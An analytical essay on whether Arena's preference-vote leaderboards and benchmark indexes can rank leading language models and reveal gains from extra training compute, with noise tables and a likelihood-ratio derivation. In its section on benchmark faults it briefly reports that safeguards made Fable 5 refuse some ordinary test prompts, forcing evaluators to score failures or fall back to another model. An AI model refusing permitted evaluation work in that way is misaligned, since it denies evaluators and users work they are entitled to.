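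In an early LMSYS experiment, graduate students looked up facts and judged the same battles as the crowd. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Llama 2 13B was 30% to 46% wider in the students' votes than in the crowd's. If careful judging widened the gaps among Arena's current top 30 models by the same proportion, their 45-point span would grow to about 60 or 65 points. The effect could be larger now, because the leading models' errors are harder to find than Llama 2's were. Even so, better judges alone probably wouldn't separate the leading models much if the prompts stayed the same.

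### Leaderboards that ask more of the models

Arena's leaderboard for web development meets both conditions more often. Visitors ask for a web page and compare two results, so even someone who can't read code can see a broken button or a missing feature. On 23 November, the top 30 models spanned 186 points (1,824 to 1,638), compared with 45 on the text leaderboard. The first model would beat the thirtieth in about 74% of web battles and 56% of text battles.

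The two leaderboards list different models, which could explain part of that contrast, but the seven models on both still spanned 45 points on text and 165 on web development. Gemini 4 Carbon also changed places with Fable 5.2, leading it by 24 points on text and trailing it by 55 on web development. Both gaps are well outside their margins of error.

The web-development scores also line up better with tests. Six of the models on that leaderboard come in the same order on the Intelligence Index:

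| Model | Arena, web development | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,824 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,819 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,764 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,743 | 55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,683 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,658 | 32 |

Six models are a small sample, and the first two are too close on Arena to separate. Arena also ran Fable 5.2 at "xHigh", one step below the setting that Artificial Analysis used. A wide range of models makes agreement easier, as it did for the French votes, but a useful measure should spread models out when they really differ. Only a quarter of the Intelligence Index is coding, so the agreement doesn't come simply from testing the same skill twice.

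A wider spread between models does not by itself prove that a ranking is valid. Visitors judging web pages respond to colours and layout, which might separate models as strongly as working code does. Arena could distinguish the two effects by automatically checking whether each page does what the visitor asked and comparing the results with the votes.

Arena's leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, ranks them by a percentage that IT之家 calls net improvement, not by Bradley–Terry scores. The table also reports signals such as whether the task was confirmed successful, the balance of praise and complaints, how well the user could steer the model, and how often the model made tool-use errors that amount to hallucination. In late November, Fable 5.2 led with 27.4% (±3.0), ahead of Opus 5.5 with 19.1% (±2.1). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th with 3.9%.

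Fable 5.2 is clearly first on agent tasks, first or tied for first on web development, and seventh among nearly equal models on text. Confirmed success is closer to an answer key than a preference between two replies is, though praise and complaints also reflect users' tastes. The agent leaderboard's percentages can't be converted into the points used on the other two leaderboards, so the size of Fable's lead on agent tasks can't be compared with the gaps on those leaderboards.

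### The benchmarks have faults too

Benchmark scores can also mislead, because developers can train for well-known tests, as they can for Arena. Epoch AI says this may make its index overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for tests more aggressively.

In October, Artificial Analysis updated its index to version 5, which bases 60% of the score on private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. One would expect this if open-weight models had been tuned for the public tests, but the new tests are also harder, which would separate strong models from weaker ones anyway.

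Benchmarks also stop being informative as models improve. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, the measure with the highest correlation with the French votes, from its index because leading models had saturated it. A saturated test can still separate good models from poor ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation, but it can't rank the best. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

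Some benchmarks are badly made. Epoch AI has begun auditing benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results of eight reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for a verdict.

It can also be unclear what a benchmark score measures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5 refuse some test prompts, and evaluators had to either count each refusal as a failure or send the prompt to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, so part of the score came from another model. Its page for Fable 5.2 also carries a "Default Fallback" label. If the substitute is weaker, the fallback lowers Fable's score, so it can't explain Fable's lead over Muse Wonder.

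Anyone who combines tests into an index must also decide how much each one counts, and that choice can change the order of the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. In the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on one of the two coding tests but finished 12 points behind the leader overall. The weights affect these rankings in the same way that the mix of voters affects Arena's.

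A high score on a benchmark index doesn't guarantee good work in practice either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that top the Epoch index.

These faults don't justify the text leaderboard's ranking of Fable 5.2, because the measures that put it first have different weaknesses. The Epoch index uses many benchmarks, and the Intelligence Index relies largely on private ones. Arena's own visitors ranked it at or near the top for web pages and agent tasks. Cronbach and Meehl would count agreement between such different methods as evidence that they reflect the same attribute. Only the text votes disagree, and this is sufficiently explained by how few prompts need the extra capability.

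Preference votes reflect flaws that most answer keys don't cover. A correct reply can bury the answer, miss the point of a vague question or lecture the person who asked. Visitors notice these flaws even if no benchmark author anticipated them. Benchmark makers have started trying to measure these qualities too. Artificial Analysis now scores models on varied language, clear structure and use of filler. Its index also includes AA-Briefcase, a test scored partly by comparing pieces of work in pairs, which counts presentation as well as verifiable success.

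Votes can also test claims about how a model communicates. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's announcement that testers found Fable 5.2 communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models. Clearer answers should win votes even on easy prompts, where capability makes no difference. On 23 November, Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 both had 1,503 points, with a margin of error of about ±10 points on the difference. If visitors found the new model clearer, that won it no more than about 1.5 extra battles in a hundred.

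## How large a change counts as evidence about scaling

Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the computation it used for its last one, and the new model enters Arena's text leaderboard 20 points higher. The extra computation could have caused the gain, but so could newer tuning, a change in style or a lucky choice among privately tested variants. The gain is evidence that the extra computation helped only if a gain like this is more probable when the computation helped than when it did not. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities a likelihood ratio. At a ratio of one, the gain is not evidence either way, and ten to one is a common standard for strong evidence.

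No one has published such a ratio for Arena. The threshold below is an original estimate, with each assumption stated where it is used. It depends on σ, the typical gap between two models' scores when neither gained anything from extra training compute, and g, the expected gain from the extra compute.

### How far scores differ without extra compute

Sampling error is the easiest part of σ to measure. If one leading model has a margin of ±8 points and another ±5, the standard error of their gap is about 5 points.

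Pairs that differ only in reasoning effort show how much a setting can add.

| Model | Settings | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High, standard | 1,503, 1,496 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High, standard | 1,501, 1,494 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (August) | Max, High | 1,490, 1,492 | −2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | xHigh, High | 1,512, 1,513 | −1 |

The gaps for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are probably real, because IT之家 listed similar gaps of 8 and 10 points in early August. The Neon pair is weaker evidence, because Arena may have relabelled one set of votes. The High entry had 5,555 votes on 23 November, and a week later IT之家 listed the xHigh entry with 5,611 votes and the High entry was gone. Arena had also given the High entry 1,518 points on 18 November. The typical size of the four gaps is 5 points.

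Tuning matters far more. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) lists the Arena scores of about 50 open models as of early 2025. Seven of these are chat models that several teams tuned from the same small base model, Mistral 7B, and their scores range from 1,008 to 1,091, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Google's retuned version of Gemma 7B, released about six weeks after the original, scored 47 points higher. The gap between two models' scores includes chance variation from tuning both, so a standard deviation of 30 points per model becomes 30 × √2, or about 42 points, for the gap.

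Leading developers now tune their models in more similar ways, and the top scores are closer together. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, all at High, score between 1,482 and 1,507, with a standard deviation of 10. The score for Opus 5 dates from August. This implies a standard deviation of about 14 points for the gap between two models. Some of the spread must reflect real improvement, so 14 may be too high for tuning alone. The estimate also comes from one careful developer and would not cover a case like Llama 4 Maverick.

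Style control may remove too much or too little of the effect of length and formatting. In the first round of RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues found that style control reduced the leading model's advantage by 20 points. If a correction of that size could be wrong by half in either direction, the error would be up to 10 points either way.

Scores also drift when a model does not change. Eight models appear both in IT之家's digest of 3 August and on the tables of late November. Their scores moved by −12, −5, −2, −1, −1, +1, +2 and +3 points, a root-mean-square change of about 5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max dropped the most. It entered in fifth place with 3,327 votes and was 26th by late November with 41,147. Much of that drop is probably due to chance having inflated its early score.

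A five-point margin is too small for comparisons over longer periods. Arena put its votes through a new data pipeline in January 2026, and in May it began counting battles that start inside ordinary chats, which have longer and harder prompts and never end in a tie. Google's Gemma 2 9B had 1,190 points in the early 2025 data. In November 2026, a version retuned by outsiders had 1,280 points but stood only ten places above the original, so that part of the scale has probably moved up by dozens of points. Comparing scores within one table is therefore much safer than comparing them across two.

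Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Source of difference | Typical effect on a gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | 5 |
| Reasoning effort | 5 |
| Tuning | 14 |
| Style that the control misses or overcorrects | 10 |
| Drift and small changes of method | 5 |
| Combined | 19 |

The total of 19 may be slightly too high because the sum treats the sources as independent. They overlap a little, since tuning changes style and chance affects every row. For the small open models of 2023 and 2024, tuning alone gives 42. Unlimited votes would remove only the sampling error and reduce the total from 19 to 18.6.

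### What ten times the compute has been worth

Pimpale and colleagues fitted Arena scores to training compute, using only frontier models, those for which no model with less compute had a higher score. They found a nearly straight line between the score and the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.91). The fit is this close partly because dropping every model below the frontier removes most of the scatter.

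Their data list the number of parameters and training tokens for 38 of the models, which allows a wider fit. The usual approximation of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers. A fit to all 38 models that includes release date gives 76 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and another 80 points for each year later a model was released at the same compute. The end of this section works through the fit.

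A 76-point difference is a win rate of 61%, which is small compared with the gains from scaling in board games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that programs gained about 500 points, a win rate of 95%, for each tenfold increase in compute. The rules of a board game determine who wins, whereas on Arena a better answer wins only if the visitor notices that it is better.

Preference scores also flattened in early experiments. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), contractors made about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes that had all received the same instructions. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion.

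### Growth in points, then and now

Chen and colleagues calculated that a model drawn from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 battles. That corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.78/0.22), or 220 points. The average rating rose slightly more, by 245 points, which would correspond to an 80% win rate. The two figures differ because the models in each month varied widely in strength, and very lopsided pairs add little to an average win rate. A gain of 220 points over 15 months is 176 points a year.

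The top of the leaderboard has risen much more slowly since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro joined on 18 November 2025 and ranked first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* around the end of that year. On Arena's table of 22 November 2026, it ranked 24th with about 1,486 points, and the new leader had 1,527. That is a gain of 41 points in a year, under a quarter of the earlier pace. Both scores come from the same table, so changes of method between the two years do not affect the comparison. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the earlier one describes the average model on the site, including weak models that later disappeared.

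The trend line from Pimpale and colleagues gives the same impression. *What is LMArena actually measuring* reports that the line rises by 159 points a year and that the leading models of mid-2025 were above it. GPT-5 at High had 1,442 points against a predicted 1,406, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,455 against 1,384. One explanation the post suggests is that models became more persuasive. A change of scale is at least as plausible, because Arena made style control the default in May 2025, after the paper had appeared. Extended to late November 2026, the line reaches about 1,612 points, 85 more than the leading model had.

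One reason for the slowdown is that most prompts on the text leaderboard no longer need the extra capability. Returns to compute may also be falling. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to the logarithm of training compute, controlling for developer and period. Among major developers' models, the coefficient on compute was 1.096 for those below the median compute and 0.467 for those above it. The fit used the log-odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage correct, so a simple ceiling at 100% does not explain the drop.

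*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines how diminishing returns affect the gaps between rivals. In its theoretical model, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and its payoff is its average win rate minus its costs. A developer that lags in one capability gains more there from the same investment, so rivals can catch up quickly and the frontier becomes crowded. Arena's data fit this account, since developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, while keeping some of their particular strengths. The model explains small leads better than it explains the slow rise in the leader's own score. It also implies that the same increase in compute may produce a smaller lead than it would have in 2023.

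Developers have also changed where they use compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On Arena's November 2026 table, GPT-4.5 is 96th and GPT-5 at High is 113th. This ranking matches the order of training compute, but it counts against using votes to measure progress, since GPT-5 was better at most tasks with checkable answers.

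### The missing compute figures

Fitting the trend directly to today's leaders would require their training compute, which developers rarely publish. For this reason, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead of compute for their forecasts in early 2025. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* lists o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus among the models for which Epoch AI had no estimate. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's research page is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 50 times the compute of the largest of the 38 open models, so applying their 76 points to the leaders means extrapolating far beyond the data.

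Epoch AI does estimate that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 factors of ten. If the leaders of 2025 and 2026 kept to that pace, there are three rough ways to get g for a tenfold increase:

- Crediting all 41 points of the past year's gain to compute gives 41/0.70, or 59 points. This is a ceiling, because it leaves nothing for better data and tuning.
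- In the fit to the 38 models, compute would account for 76 × 0.70 = 53 points of a year's gain and later release for 80, so compute's share is 40%. Forty per cent of 59 is 23 points.
- If returns on Arena fell in the same proportion as on MMLU-Pro, 76 shrinks to 32 points.

The calculation below uses 32, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but those budgets also pay for experiments and serving customers, so we can't tell from them how much compute went into any one model.

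### The threshold for one pair of models

Let Δ be the observed gain. Assume that Δ scatters in a bell curve of width σ, centred on zero if the extra compute did nothing and on g if it delivered the expected gain. Dividing the height of the second curve at Δ by the height of the first gives

likelihood ratio = exp[g(Δ − g/2)/σ²]

The ratio is exactly 1 when the gain is half the expected one. Setting it to 10 and solving for the gain gives

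Δ = g/2 + 2.3σ²/g

If the expected gain g is 60 points and σ is 30, ten-to-one evidence requires an observed gain of 65 points. If g is 20, it requires 114 points, more than twice the 45 that separated first from 30th place in November 2026. A small expected gain is hard to tell from no gain, so only an extreme result strongly favours one over the other.

Increasing the expected gain g lowers the threshold only up to a point, because a modest result then falls well short of the prediction. The threshold reaches its minimum of 2.15σ when g is also 2.15σ. With a σ of 19, that minimum is 41 points, whatever we assume about compute.

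This makes the threshold fairly insensitive to g. It is 42 points with the estimate of 32 points per tenfold increase in compute, 48 with 23, and 44 with 59. The next table applies the same formula to other increases in compute. Its last column uses the figures from the open models of 2023 and 2024, which are 76 points per tenfold increase and a σ of 42.

| Extra training compute | Expected gain, 2026 leaders | Threshold, 2026 leaders | Threshold, open models of 2023–24 |
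|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (about three months' growth) | 5.6 points | 151 points | 310 points |
| 5 times (about a year's growth) | 22.4 | 48 | 103 |
| 10 times | 32 | 42 | 91 |
| 100 times | 64 | 45 | 103 |

Developers now release new versions every few months, so the top row is the usual case. If compute grew by half between two releases, the expected gain is a third the size of the noise, and no plausible gain on the text leaderboard could show that the extra compute caused it.

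In November 2026, 42 points separated first place from about 25th, so a model would have had to climb from about 25th to first for its gain to be ten-to-one evidence that a tenfold increase in compute had helped. The ratio falls to 3.5 for a 30-point gain and 1.4 for a 20-point gain. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon would have a ratio of 0.45 if Carbon had used ten times the compute, so it would count slightly against the compute having helped.

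### Where the formula misleads

The bell curve greatly overstates the evidence from large gains. With g at 32 and σ at 19, a 100-point gain has a likelihood ratio of about 1,700. But the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick outscored the downloadable version from the same training run by more than 100 points. If one release in twenty has unusual tuning, with a σ of 50 instead of 19, the ratio for a 100-point gain falls to 3.5, because unusual tuning becomes a good explanation for a jump that large. Under this assumption, the ratio peaks at about 20, near a gain of 60 points, and then declines. A very large jump on Arena is therefore a reason to check first how the developer tuned the model.

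The example with a g of 20 and a σ of 30 has a related fault. A gain of 114 points would be nearly four standard deviations above zero and more than three above 20. Such a gain is unlikely under either explanation, and the ratio of ten means only that it is ten times as likely under one as under the other. Anyone who saw such a gain should suspect that σ was wrong.

The formula also assumes that a new model would gain nothing on average without more compute, but new models also get newer data and tuning. If 60% of the leaders' recent gain of 41 points a year came from such sources, a model released a year after its predecessor would gain about 25 points with no extra compute. This moves both bell curves, and therefore the threshold, up by 25 points. For a year's fivefold growth in compute, the threshold rises from 48 to 73 points, well above what the top of the leaderboard gained in that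 year. Private testing can raise it further. If a developer picks the new model from ten variants and picked the old one from three, and the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, the selection adds about 7 points.

A ratio near one does not show that compute did nothing. Tests with right answers give independent evidence that compute helps. For example, Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by around 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute, once models pass 10²⁴ operations. A 10-point gain on Arena gives people little or no reason to change their minds about whether compute helps, whatever they believed before.

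### What a trend across many models adds

Fitting a line through many models averages out much of the noise that spoils a single pair. If k models have scores that scatter around the line by s points, the standard error of the slope is

s / (√k × standard deviation of log₁₀ compute)

The 38 open models from Pimpale and colleagues range in compute from about 2 × 10²² operations to nearly 10²⁵, and their log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 0.70. Fitting score to log compute alone gives a slope of 89 points per tenfold increase. Compute accounts for 59% of the variation in scores, and the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 53 points. The standard error of the slope is therefore 53 / (√38 × 0.70), or 12 points. A slope estimated from a single pair of models a factor of ten apart in compute would have a standard error of 53 × √2, or 75 points, so it would take 37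 such pairs to match the precision of the fit.

The slope depends heavily on one weak model, Dolly 12B from 2023, which scored only 822 points. Leaving it out lowers the slope to 77, with an error of 11. Several of the other models are retuned copies of the same base models, so there are fewer than 38 independent observations and the true error is somewhat larger.

Chance can't explain the trend. A slope of about 80 with an error of 11 would give a likelihood ratio in the billions. But that ratio only compares a trend with no trend, so even a tight fit doesn't rule out some other cause that rises along with compute.

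Newer tuning is the obvious candidate. Adding release date to the fit lowers the compute slope from 89 to 76, with an error of 11, and gives an effect of 80 points a year, with an error of 20. Simple arithmetic connects the two slopes. Among these models, ten times the compute went with a release date 0.16 years later, and

89 = 76 + 80 × 0.16

The correction is small because the 38 models include many small recent ones and some large old ones, so the fit can separate the effect of size from that of date. At the frontier, size and date rise together. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.43 years, and the same arithmetic gives an apparent slope of 76 + 80 × 1.43, or 190 points, for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute would account for only 40% of that slope. A fit restricted to frontier models has little information to distinguish a slope of 76 from one of 190,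 even if the points lie close to a straight line.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of date is about this large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability on tests. The median estimate was about a tenfold reduction a year, but individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. In the 38-model fit, a release date one year later has the same effect as about 11 times the compute (10^(80/76)). The two figures agree partly by luck, because both have large errors.

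Release date also gave better forecasts than compute when Pimpale and colleagues tested them on models left out of their fits. They predicted an Arena score, then used it to predict results on tests with right answers. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points starting from release date and 19.7 starting from compute. Release date reflects everything that improves over time, including compute, so it helps with forecasting but can't show what caused the gains.

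Sibling models offer a cleaner comparison. Developers often release several sizes of a model on the same day, after similar post-training, so neither date nor fashion in tuning separates them. The table compares the largest and smallest model in the seven releases where their compute differs at least sevenfold ("B" stands for billions of parameters):

| Family | Sizes | Ratio of compute | Score gap | Points per tenfold increase |
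|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27B and 2B | 88 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemma 1 | 7B and 2B | 7 | 47 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 70B and 7B | 10 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3 | 70B and 8B | 8.75 | 54 | 57 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 7B and 2B | 7 | 63 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B and 8B | 8.75 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32B and 4B | 8 | 137 | 152 |

The average is 73 points, close to the 76 in the fit with release dates, but the seven figures range from 41 to 152. This is the best evidence in the data that training compute itself raises Arena scores. Most of the models are small, though, and some gains shrink as models get larger, even within a family. Qwen1.5 gained 82 points from 4B to 7B but only 16 from 14B to 32B.

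A comparable study of the 2026 leaders would need 17 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of 32 points per tenfold increase in compute, if the models' compute were spread evenly over a factor of ten. This calculation uses a noise of about 13 points in each score (19 divided by √2). The developers would have to disclose the compute, because outside estimates that were typically off by a factor of 1.6 would shrink the fitted slope from 32 to about 22.

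A developer could learn more by training two models with the same data and post-training but a tenfold difference in compute, then entering both on Arena in the same week at the same reasoning effort. This would remove most of the noise from tuning and drift. The remaining noise, from sampling error and style, would have a σ of about 11 points, and the threshold for ten-to-one evidence would fall from 42 points to 25.
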